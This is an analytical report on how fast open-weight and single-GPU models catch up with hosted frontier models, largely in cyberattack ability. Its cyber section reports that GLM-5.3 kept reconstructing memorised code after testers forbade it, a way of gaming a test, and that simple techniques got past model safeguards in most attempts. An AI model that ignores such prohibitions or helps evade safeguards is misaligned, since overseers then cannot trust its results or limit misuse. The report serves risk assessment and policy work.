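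The score of 52 also depends on very long reasoning. The cloud vendor Qubrid lists 44 points for the same model at medium effort and 35 without reasoning. A home card handles long reasoning worst. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* reports that llama.cpp, the program many home users rely on, took about 30 minutes to produce its first token on a very long text. The testers suspected a software fault, which a later version may fix, but the model was not yet useful for such work on the card, even though its file fit.

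Artificial Analysis later replaced many of the tests in its index with harder ones. On the new version, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives the model 20 points, down from 52, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B* gives that model 4, down from 39 in April. The hosted models' scores will have fallen too, because the tests are harder. But Qwen3.8 27B used to score about a third higher than Gemma 4 31B and now scores five times as high. Models that look similar on an easier test can be far apart on a harder one, which is a reason to treat the 5.3-month lag as the low end.

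One-card models did fairly well on one specialised test outside the usual set. *Qiskit QuantumKatas* (2026) tested models on exercises in programming quantum computers. Gemma 4 31B passed 68.0%, the best result among the open models tested. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, which is almost four times the size of Gemma, passed 65.7%, and GPT-5.5 passed 83.1%. The paper also cites an earlier project in which a 4-billion-parameter model trained specifically to generate quantum circuits outperformed GPT-5 at that task. If a misuse depends on one narrow skill, a small model with special training might acquire that skill well before small models catch up in general.

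### Why abilities move to smaller hardware

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two consequences of progress in AI. They start from the money i that a developer spends on computing power for training. Better chips turn the same money into more calculations, and better algorithms turn the same calculations into a more capable model:

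performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h stands for the hardware and f_a for the algorithms. As both improve, a fixed level of performance becomes cheaper to reach, which the paper calls the access effect, and a fixed budget buys higher performance, which it calls the performance effect. The largest spenders also benefit from the performance effect, so they can stay ahead even while everyone else gains access to the performance those spenders had before.

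Epoch's scores show both effects in the Qwen case. Between April 2025 and February 2026, something close to o3's ability went from requiring a hosted service to running on a gaming card, while the best hosted score rose from 147.3 to 156.6. For a fixed capability threshold, only the access effect matters. The performance effect determines how much stronger defenders' models are by then, although Pilz and his co-authors caution that in some fields, such as biotechnology, even a superior model may not be enough for defence.

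Their model concerns the cost of training. Once a developer publishes the weights, users do not have to pay that cost again, and the main obstacle to running the model is the memory on their graphics card. For one consumer card to run a model that capable, either the same ability has to fit in a smaller file or the card needs more memory.

Better graphics cards have done little to shorten the lag, because their memory has grown slowly. NVIDIA's RTX 3090 had 24 GB in 2020 and the RTX 5090 had 32 GB in 2025, an increase of about 7% a year. Faster chips make a model more pleasant to use but don't help it fit in memory.

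Quantization has contributed more, but its savings are limited. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 cuts the file to a quarter of its size, and a developer can do that only once. Some developers are now trying to use fewer than 4 bits. *Qwen3.8-27B-Escha-W2* is a version of the August model that uses roughly 2.5 bits for most parameters and has 10.15 GB of weights. Its makers found that it got only one more question wrong on GPQA Diamond than an 8-bit version. If that result holds up, the 32 GB card has room for about 60 billion parameters rather than 40. The hobbyist Mark Bartlett got a less encouraging result from an even smaller version, a 7.2 GB file in which each parameter has one of only three values. *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field* (Bartlett, 2026) reports that this version got 12 of 47 items right on a test of routing requests, whereas the usual 4-bit version got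 19.

Most of the movement therefore has to come from training, which now gets more ability out of the same number of parameters. Distillation is one of the main ways to do this. In distillation a small model, the student, learns from the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. For a reasoning model the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The developer gives the teacher a large set of problems and saves its answers, including the reasoning that leads to them.
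2. Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics or coding, the developer discards wrong answers.
3. The developer trains the student to reproduce the remaining text one token at a time.

In the third step, training lowers the student's average surprise at each token the teacher wrote:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p_student(token t | all earlier tokens)

N is the number of tokens, and p_student is the probability that the student assigned to the teacher's actual next token. If that probability is always 1, the loss is zero. A developer who has the teacher's weights can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigned to all possible next tokens. These carry more information than the text alone because they show which other tokens were nearly as likely. Users of a hosted teacher usually get only the text.

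Distillation helps because a small model learns slowly from trial and error on hard problems. If it almost never finds a correct solution, it gets almost no signal about how to improve. A teacher model's worked solution provides a signal at every token, including in steps the small model would not have found.

In one example from Epoch's data, Qwen2.5 32B, released in September 2024, scored 47% on GPQA Diamond and 26 on the Intelligence Index. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a Qwen model of the same size, trained on the outputs of its much larger R1, that scored 62% and 41. The same card could now run a model that matched the best GPQA score of any hosted model from before o1. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on broad knowledge, the score rose only from 70% to 74%. Training on R1's outputs seems to have improved the model's ability to work through problems more than its knowledge of facts.

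Catching up in this way also costs much less than advancing the frontier. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) puts the cost of a frontier training run at about $1.5 billion in 2026. It estimates that a developer who starts from an existing open model can reach the level of the previous frontier for tens of millions of dollars, falling to single-digit millions by 2030. These figures come from a scenario, not from companies' accounts, but a gap this large would help explain why so many laboratories can afford to publish small, capable models.

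### A formula for the wait

A rough forecast of the wait needs two numbers. Let G be the factor by which the resources needed for an ability must fall before it fits on the card, and r the factor by which they fall each year. After t years the requirement has fallen by r multiplied by itself t times, or rᵗ. The ability fits when rᵗ = G, so

t = ln G / ln r

GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and the 32 GB card holds about 40 billion, so G is 18.8. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.7 trillion parameters, so its G is 42.5.

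Published values of r differ widely. Pilz and his co-authors cite a study of image recognition in which the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed accuracy halved every nine months, or fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. For language models, Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given ECI score falls by a factor of about six a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

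The highest estimate is one of the few that concern size directly. The investor Tunguz calculated that the number of parameters needed to match GPT-4o on HumanEval, an old public set of short programming exercises, fell by a factor of 450 in 23 months, or a factor of about 24 a year. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so the starting point must be a guess. A factor of 450 on a model with about 4 billion parameters implies a starting size of 1.8 trillion, which is also the figure Epoch lists for the original GPT-4.

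| Resource measured | r per year | Wait for GLM-5.2 (G = 18.8) | Wait for DeepSeek V4 Pro (G = 42.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, image recognition | 2.5 | 38 months | 49 months |
| Price, low estimate | 5 | 22 months | 28 months |
| Training compute, language models | 6 | 20 months | 25 months |
| Price, high estimate | 10 | 15 months | 20 months |
| Parameters, HumanEval | 24 | 11 months | 14 months |

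Only the last row measures something close to what has to fit on the card. Reducing training compute, the arithmetic a developer does once to build a model, lets more developers build one but does not shrink the model file. The price users pay for answers falls when chips get cheaper, when providers compete, or when a model activates fewer of its parameters for each token, but none of these reduces the memory needed.

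The memory a task requires can also fall while its price rises, because a small model can make up for some of its missing parameters by reasoning with more tokens. Qwen3.8 27B costs $3.53 per task on the new Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis considers expensive for an open model of its size. A patient user at home might accept this trade, since memory is a hard limit and the extra tokens only take more time and electricity.

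Epoch's ECI scores allow a rough check on the rate at which model size falls. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, from 25 July 2025, scores 145.8, and the 35-billion-parameter model released 215 days later scores 144.9. Size fell 6.7-fold in that time, or about 25-fold a year, which is close to Tunguz's figure. Both rates are probably too high as general rules, because they hold only if nobody could have built a smaller model with the same ability at the start.

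The same assumption makes G too large. Mixture-of-experts models use more memory to reduce arithmetic, so an ordinary model, which uses all its parameters for every token, can match a mixture-of-experts model at a smaller size. According to Artificial Analysis, the ordinary Qwen3.5 27B scored as high as a Qwen3.5 mixture-of-experts model with 122 billion parameters, 4.5 times as many. If the same ratio holds for GLM-5.2, the real G is about 4.2. The wait is then 11 months at a rate of 5-fold a year and 7 months at 10-fold.

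One practitioner has forecast that a model in the class of GLM-5.2 will run on a single RTX 5090 in about 18 months. With G at 18.8 in the formula, the requirement would have to fall by a factor of about 7 a year for that to happen. This rate is within the published range for price and slightly faster than Epoch's estimate for training compute. Qwen3.8 27B came within a point of GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index after two months, so either the forecast was much too cautious or the two models are less alike than their scores suggest. The second explanation is at least partly plausible, because Qwen3.8 27B reasons slowly and earlier models its size had poor factual knowledge.

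### Waiting for an open model, then for a small one

The lag of one-card models has two parts:

one-card lag = lag of open models of any size + shrinking time

The shrinking gap is between the first open-weight model of any size to reach a given score and the first that fits on one consumer graphics card. A criminal group with a server only has to wait for the first of these models, while someone with a gaming computer has to wait for the second.

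The 35-billion-parameter Qwen model passed 144.9 points on the ECI 10.3 months after o3. About one third of that lag was the 100 days between o3 and Qwen3-235B, the first open-weight model to pass that score in Epoch's May 2026 data. The other two thirds was the 215 days (7.1 months) before the smaller model passed it too.

This split is less certain than the total. In the scores Epoch published by December 2026, Qwen3-235B has 143 points, one fewer than the small model. If Qwen3-235B is excluded for that reason, the first open-weight model at this level is Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from 6 November 2025. The lag of open models then rises to 6.7 months and the shrinking time falls to 3.6. A small revision can move the boundary by months because the best open-weight scores rose slowly in this period, from 145.8 in July 2025 to 148.2 the following January.

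On the Intelligence Index, the lag for Qwen3.8 27B consists of 3.4 months until GLM-5.2 and 1.9 months of shrinking time. In the first ECI result, the shrinking time was the longer part. A plausible range for the shrinking time in 2026 is therefore two to seven months.

The lag could grow as the largest open models get larger. All else being equal, each doubling of their size adds ln 2 / ln r years to the lag, or about five months if r is 5 a year and three and a half months if r is 10. DeepSeek V4 Pro has seven times as many parameters as Qwen3-235B. If the extra size brings abilities that a small model cannot easily imitate, home users will fall further behind people with servers.

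A few laboratories produce the strongest small models, so the gap between small models and the best open-weight model depends heavily on when one of those laboratories last released something. In April 2026 the best open-weight model on the Intelligence Index, GLM-5.1, had 51 points and the best model under 32 billion parameters had 42, a gap of 9. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives Kimi K3 60 points in August, 8 more than Qwen3.8 27B. But until Qwen3.8 27B came out, the best model in its size class was its predecessor, Qwen3.6 27B, which had 38 points on the same version of the index, so the gap had been 22.

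Larger open models may even speed up the development of the next small ones. A better large model produces better training examples for a small one, and when the large model's weights are public, any developer can run it on as many problems as they can afford, without a provider's permission. This would explain how the size of the leading models could multiply while the time until a small model matched them stayed at a few months.

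Factual knowledge is the clearest exception. A model can learn one method and apply it to many problems, but it has to store separate facts in its parameters. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, Epoch AI lists 40% for an Alibaba open-weight model with the same release date as Qwen3-235B and 20% for the 35-billion-parameter model, although their general scores are one point apart. Google's model from April 2026 scores 10%, and the best model of any kind scores 94%. Artificial Analysis found the same weakness on its knowledge test, which deducts points for wrong answers. Qwen3.5 27B scored −42, a 397-billion-parameter model from the same family scored −30, and GPT-5 scored −10.

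A home user can partly make up for this by connecting the model to a search engine or giving it documents, so a missing fact is a weaker obstacle than a missing skill. But the user has to know what to look for, and long documents use up working memory. For misuses that depend on broad expert knowledge, the shrinking time is probably longer than estimates based on the general indices.

The shrinking time also depends on what else is in the computer. Axel Labs' *Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090* (2026), a demonstration filmed by the company that sells the software, shows a 748-billion-parameter model running with a single 24 GB gaming card. It produced 79 tokens per second, much faster than most people read. The card held only a small part of the model. The machine had a server processor and used 468 GiB of ordinary memory, whereas the gaming computer Tom's Hardware used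 for its tests has 64 GB. Anyone who can buy that much memory can skip the shrinking time, at least for models of this kind, and only has to wait for the weights.

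## The lag in cyberattack ability

A general index can be a very poor guide to when open-weight models gain a particular attack skill. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out about a month apart in the summer of 2026 and effectively tie on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. They are far apart on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test that gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and measures how far the model gets towards full control of the program. In a joint test by AISI and CAISI, K3 gained full control with none of the flaws, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. When Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). Different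 test set-ups may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by further training (fine-tuning) the finished GLM-5.2, and released it about two months after GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 and found its ability to develop exploits more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). A developer can evidently raise one skill this much without building a new model, and an index that averages many skills understates the change.

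The general lag can be longer or shorter than the lag in cyberattack ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall but only four months behind in cyber ability, where it resembled Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch AI reports a cyber lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, which is longer than the four-month average lag on Epoch's general index.

### Short tasks and long attacks

Each of AISI's narrow tasks tests a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out how a finished program works. Its cyber ranges are simulated computer networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack, from first access to the final goal.

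AISI used 70 narrow tasks for its July 2026 comparison. Eighteen suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 call for one to three years of experience, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months old. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months old. AISI found the same matches when it used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task.

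AISI gives the most detail about a range called The Last Ones, which has about 20 computers in four subnetworks. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then got no further, stopping about where Opus 4.5 had, so its lag here was almost seven months instead of four. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been at the cyber frontier even at release. V4-Pro's lag on this range must therefore be more than seven months, which is longer than AISI's headline estimate of four to seven months.

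That headline range is shorter than the six to ten months AISI had measured internally for open-weight models from January to September 2025. The lag on narrow tasks probably shrank. The evidence that it shrank for long attacks is weaker, because GLM-5.2's lag of almost seven months and V4-Pro's longer lag both fall within the old range.

AISI gives the network results less weight than those from the narrow tasks, partly because it has only a few ranges. It also cannot tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. Tests by the security company Irregular suggest that the main problem was sustaining a long task. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 had technical depth comparable to that of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but completed none of the multi-stage scenarios. It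 often managed the early stages of an attack but then failed to build on them.

GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Irregular had seen the same progression in hosted models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before the first open-weight completions. By then, the leading hosted models completed 9 of 10 scenarios in one test and 12 of 12 in another, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*.

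One completion in several attempts is a lenient standard. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects single-run success rates on the same benchmark. Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs, Mythos Preview completed 29.2%, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, completed none.

### The price of trying again

An attacker who can afford many attempts can succeed with a less reliable model, and open-weight models make attempts cheaper. Using the developers' advertised prices, AISI calculated that a network run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Opus run cost as much as about 71 V4-Pro runs.

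AISI also compared costs on narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. These are API prices. A group with its own server pays for the machine and the electricity, and its cost per run depends on how heavily it uses the server.

Repeated runs help only if each has some chance of success, so seventy runs that all stall at the same step achieve no more than one. Repetition works best on short tasks where a program can check the result, and worst in a real network, where failed attempts may alert the defenders. AISI's ranges have no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

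Refusals did little to obstruct these tests. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, even when the testers added a publicly known trick for getting around refusals. It refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks that had no openly malicious purpose. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's scenarios. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. The measured lags are thus close to those a malicious user would face.

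### What six months are worth in ability

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, measured the gap using a method from the research organisation METR. The method rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, a digest of Jack Clark's newsletter, describes the study. Lyptus used seven existing cyber benchmarks and built a new set of 291 tasks. Ten security professionals calibrated the time estimates for the new tasks. The study covered models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6. GLM-5, an earlier model in Z.ai's series, was 5.7 months behind the hosted frontier. The frontier's horizon had reached about three hours and had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety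 researchers find*.

The doubling time converts a lag into a difference in ability:

frontier's horizon ÷ open model's horizon = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Lyptus's estimates of the lag and the doubling time are equal, so GLM-5's horizon was about half the frontier's, or roughly an hour and a half. AISI estimated a shorter doubling time for the period before Mythos Preview, between 4.1 and 5.0 months depending on which model it excluded. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means the best hosted models can handle tasks about two to three times as long as the best open-weight models can.

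More tokens can make as much difference as a newer model. Lyptus gave each model two million tokens per task. agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that when Lyptus repeated GPT-5.3 Codex's failed tasks with ten million, the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That increase is larger than the gap between GLM-5 and the frontier. If open-weight models benefit similarly, an attacker could make up for much of the lag by letting one work for longer. The tasks also have a bounded scope and results that a program can check, which real operations often lack.

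### Mythos Preview and the 32-step attack

An average lag is a useful forecast only while the frontier advances steadily, and in April 2026 the frontier jumped. Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps of The Last Ones. Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, which works much like its general index, combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit building. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month, was two to three months ahead.

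Epoch AI's estimate of seven months is for the stronger of two versions of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's partners received on 7 April. The earlier, internal version was close to GPT-5.5, and some sceptics had concluded from tests of it that Anthropic was exaggerating.

The jump was clearest in exploit development. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and Epoch AI could not determine how much better Mythos Preview was, because companies spent much more on looking for flaws once they had access to the model. The difference between finding flaws and developing exploits may explain why some companies saw almost no lag in open-weight models. Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, but their benchmarks tested security investigation and finding flaws. On CAISI's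 version of ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%.

A simple calculation shows what the jump should have done to the lag. Suppose Mythos Preview was J months ahead of the old trend, and open-weight models continue to follow that trend L months behind it. They then match Mythos Preview after

wait = J + L

With J at seven months and L between four and seven, the wait is 11 to 14 months, so an equal open-weight model would appear between March and June 2027. AISI warned that the lag it measured could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump.

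The lag was much shorter on The Last Ones. Kimi K3, from the open-weight developer Moonshot, finished the whole attack in one of ten runs. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview, and planned to publish the weights at the end of that month. The lag to the first completion was therefore between three and four months.

However, K3 fell far short of the best hosted models. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Four publicly available hosted models had finished the attack by then, and the strongest finished it in six or seven runs out of ten. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

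K3's one success in ten runs shows that the attack is possible with an open-weight model, but it is also a very uncertain measurement of how often the attack would work. It is compatible with a true success rate of less than 1% or more than 40%. If the true rate is 10%, the chance of at least one success in n independent runs is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% for ten runs and 90% for 22.

GLM-5.3 seems to have caught up faster than the trend on exploits as well. On ExploitBench, Anthropic recorded 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could be chance. In an internal test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in four, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did in none. GLM-5.3 appeared in mid-August and its weights were due about two weeks later, so the lag behind Mythos Preview on this skill was between four and five months.

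Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, conclude that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's have arrived. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, so it has a commercial interest in open-weight models being seen as dangerous. But the comparison is unflattering to its own product, and two weeks earlier CAISI had independently rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

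The Cyber ECI is more reassuring. If Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months is measured back from GLM-5.3's launch, the model matches hosted models from January or February 2026, before the jump. On that index, open-weight models are still following the old trend.

| Test | Open-weight model | Hosted level it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
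| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI, combined cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| Anthropic, complete exploits on ExploitBench | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 months |
| Lyptus, time horizon | GLM-5 | hosted frontier | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | hosted frontier | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, average progress in The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
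| Irregular, first completed scenarios | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.2 | about 8 months |
| AISI and CAISI, first completion of The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | Mythos Preview | 3 to 4 months |

Apart from K3's single completion, the lags are shortest for contained tasks and longest for attacks with many dependent steps. The estimated lag is four to five months for misuse that needs only an exploit for a known flaw, and seven or eight months for misuse that needs a model to move through a network with some reliability. An open-weight equal of Mythos Preview may take even longer to arrive.

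### One developer's benchmark and an index of fifteen

Z.ai reported a CyberGym score of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 at its launch, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. These scores imply no lag. Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months and Z.ai's lead over Mythos 5 can both be accurate, because CyberGym can no longer distinguish between the best models.

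CyberGym contains 1,507 historical software flaws. The model reads a description of each flaw and has to make the affected program crash because of it. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, which puts the highest realistic score at about 95%, and it suspects that the true ceiling is lower. With this many tasks, chance alone typically moves a score near 84% by about one percentage point, which is more than GLM-5.3's 0.7-point lead over Mythos 5.

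Crashing a program is also only part of building an exploit. In Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 was clearly behind Mythos 5 on harder tests. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. On ExploitGym, where a model has to turn real flaws into complete exploits, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks within six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247. The CyberGym result, which Z.ai also published, gives a more favourable picture on its own than the company's full results do.

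Memorised code may also raise scores. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed parts of the original code from memory, and comparing that code with the altered version can reveal the flaw. When Irregular forbade such reconstruction in another test, GLM-5.3 repeatedly did it anyway. Help Net Security notes that Irregular had also seen hosted models use memorised code, so the effect on the lag is unclear. Any test on well-known software is therefore a poor guide to how a model would do on a company's private code.

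Testers also run the same benchmark differently. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24.4% in its joint test with AISI. Some testers automatically prompt a model to continue when it stops early, and Epoch AI takes the better of a model's results with and without such prompts. Safeguards can affect results even more, because a hosted model that refuses part of a test will look weaker than it is, making an open-weight model seem to have caught up. AISI and CAISI tested American models with the providers' external safeguards switched off, which an outside company normally cannot arrange.

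An index that averages many benchmarks is less affected by any one saturated or badly run test, but it can miss a real change in a single skill. If GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview at building browser exploits but lags far behind it in network attacks, the average will be wrong for both skills. A bank worried about intruders in its network and a browser maker worried about exploits should therefore plan with different lags.

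### Attack skills on one consumer card

No institute appears to have published a figure for the lag in cyberattack ability of models that fit on one consumer graphics card. All the open-weight models in the table are much too large to fit on one. The wait is therefore least well known for private users with a gaming computer.

The closest test of a smaller model is Anthropic's trial of GLM-5.3-Flash, which is less than half the size of GLM-5.3. Researchers gave it public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, and it combined them into a working exploit. Kumari reports that this took eight hours of model time, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The smaller model evidently had some of the skill of the larger model from the same generation. But it is still far too large for one consumer graphics card, experts directed it, and a single success doesn't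 show how often it would succeed.

Much smaller models may already be useful for finding flaws. Epoch AI reports that the security startup AISLE claims some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw that others have already found is much easier than searching a large program for an unknown one, and an attacker still has to build the exploit. AISLE's claim is therefore a reason to expect a short lag in recognising flaws, but not in carrying out a complete attack.

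Adding the shrinking time gives a rough estimate for the rest. This assumes, though nobody has tested it, that exploit skills take as long to reach small models as general ability did in 2026, which was two to seven months. A one-card model would then match a hosted model's cyber ability about 6 to 14 months after the hosted model appeared. For exploit development at the level of Mythos Preview, where GLM-5.3's lag was four to five months, the same sum gives 6 to 12 months, or roughly October 2026 to April 2027.

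Fine-tuning a small model the way Z.ai fine-tuned GLM-5.3 could shorten the wait, because work on a known flaw is narrow and a program can check the result.

Long attacks will probably take longer to move to a home card because they strain its memory and use many tokens. If a card averaged 1,000 tokens per second, counting both reading and writing, one of AISI's narrow attempts would take about 42 minutes to use the full 2.5 million tokens. A full network run of 100 million tokens would take 28 hours. At K3's measured success rate, a 90% chance of at least one success requires 22 runs, which would take almost a month.

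People with home computers may also lack the expertise to use such a model well. Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, told Axios in June 2026 that many of the AI-generated exploits researchers had found in real use were not very good, and that attackers' skill with the models had not caught up with their ambitions. Benchmarks come with a working set-up, a clear goal and a target known to be vulnerable. An attacker at home has to supply all three, so harm from models that run on one graphics card may begin some time after they first pass the benchmarks.

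## How much of the delay the access controls cause

Open-weight models would trail hosted ones by some months even if no provider checked users' identities, because rival developers need time to build an equal model. This lag protects people only if access controls keep would-be attackers from using the hosted model in the meantime. The delay the controls cause therefore depends on what those attackers could have done without them.

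### From internal use to a home computer

A new ability reaches different groups of people on different dates. A recent example is the skill of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building exploits.

| Stage | Date | Who could use the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | from about mid-February 2026 | Anthropic's staff |
| Restricted release | 7 April 2026 | about 40 selected organisations |
| General release of a hosted successor, Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | any customer, within the limits of its safeguards |
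| Weights of an open model with similar skill, GLM-5.3 | about 28 August 2026 | anyone who owns or rents a large enough server |
| A one-card model with similar skill | estimated October 2026 to April 2027 | anyone with a top gaming computer |

The February date is when Cloutier and colleagues assumed training ended. The August date is two weeks after GLM-5.3's launch, when Z.ai planned to publish the weights. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, confirm that Z.ai published them in August. GLM-5.3 resembles Mythos Preview only in building exploits, so the last two dates would be later for attacks on whole networks.

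People who had a server but were outside the selected organisations waited 143 days (4.7 months) after the restricted release for GLM-5.3's weights. Counted from mid-February, the delay was 6.4 months. The extra seven weeks matter to defenders with early access, but customer restrictions did not cause them, because Anthropic had not yet offered the model to any customers.

### If the weights had been public on the first day

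If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights on 7 April, a criminal group with a suitable server could have run the model that week. Keeping the model hosted and restricting access to it therefore caused the full 4.7-month delay for such a group. For cyberattack ability in general, the equivalent delay is AISI's lag of four to seven months.

A person with one gaming card would still have had to wait for a smaller model. Let O be the lag of open models of any size, S the shrinking time that followed it, and W the wait for a one-card model if the frontier weights had been public from the start. The controls then account for

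time bought = O + S − W

O and S can be estimated from past releases, but W is hypothetical.

Public weights would shorten W. Any laboratory could then distil the frontier model without its developer's permission, and volunteers would start compressing the weights at once. Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3* on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, lists 37 quantized versions and about 410,000 downloads in a month. Compression lowers the hardware requirement, but not enough on its own to fit a model of that size onto one graphics card.

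On the other hand, developers would have started shrinking the model earlier, with older methods. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, the field had had almost five more months to learn how to train good small models. The field was therefore already doing part of the work of fitting the ability into a small model during the open-model lag, and that work would have taken time in any case.

If these two effects roughly cancel, W equals S and the controls cause a delay of O, which is 4 to 7 months of the total wait of 6 to 14 months. If small models would improve at the same pace whether or not frontier weights were public, the controls cause almost no delay for home users. If training small models with the help of a public frontier model would greatly speed up their improvement, the controls cause a delay longer than O.

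Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have commercial reasons to keep their weights private, so without safety concerns they would probably still have sold access to a hosted model, but without identity checks or refusals. A would-be attacker could then have used Mythos Preview from an old laptop in April. Compared with that situation, the controls delay an attacker who has only a gaming card by the entire one-card lag.

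| What the provider could have done instead | Time bought against a user with a server | Time bought against a user with one gaming card |
|---|---|---|
| Published the weights on the first day | 4 to 7 months | about 4 to 7 months, if W equals S |
| Sold hosted access to everyone without checks | 4 to 7 months | 6 to 14 months |

Some misuse still happens during the delay because people bypass safeguards, use stolen accounts or obtain leaked weights. The length of the delay therefore overstates how much protection the access controls provide.

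### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In 2019 OpenAI deliberately delayed the full release of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It announced the model and published a small version on 14 February, then released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November.

On 22 August, 189 days after the announcement, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their own model of the same size as OpenAI's full model. They estimated that the computing would have cost about $50,000. OpenAI withheld its full model for almost nine months, but this delayed public access to a model of that size by about six.

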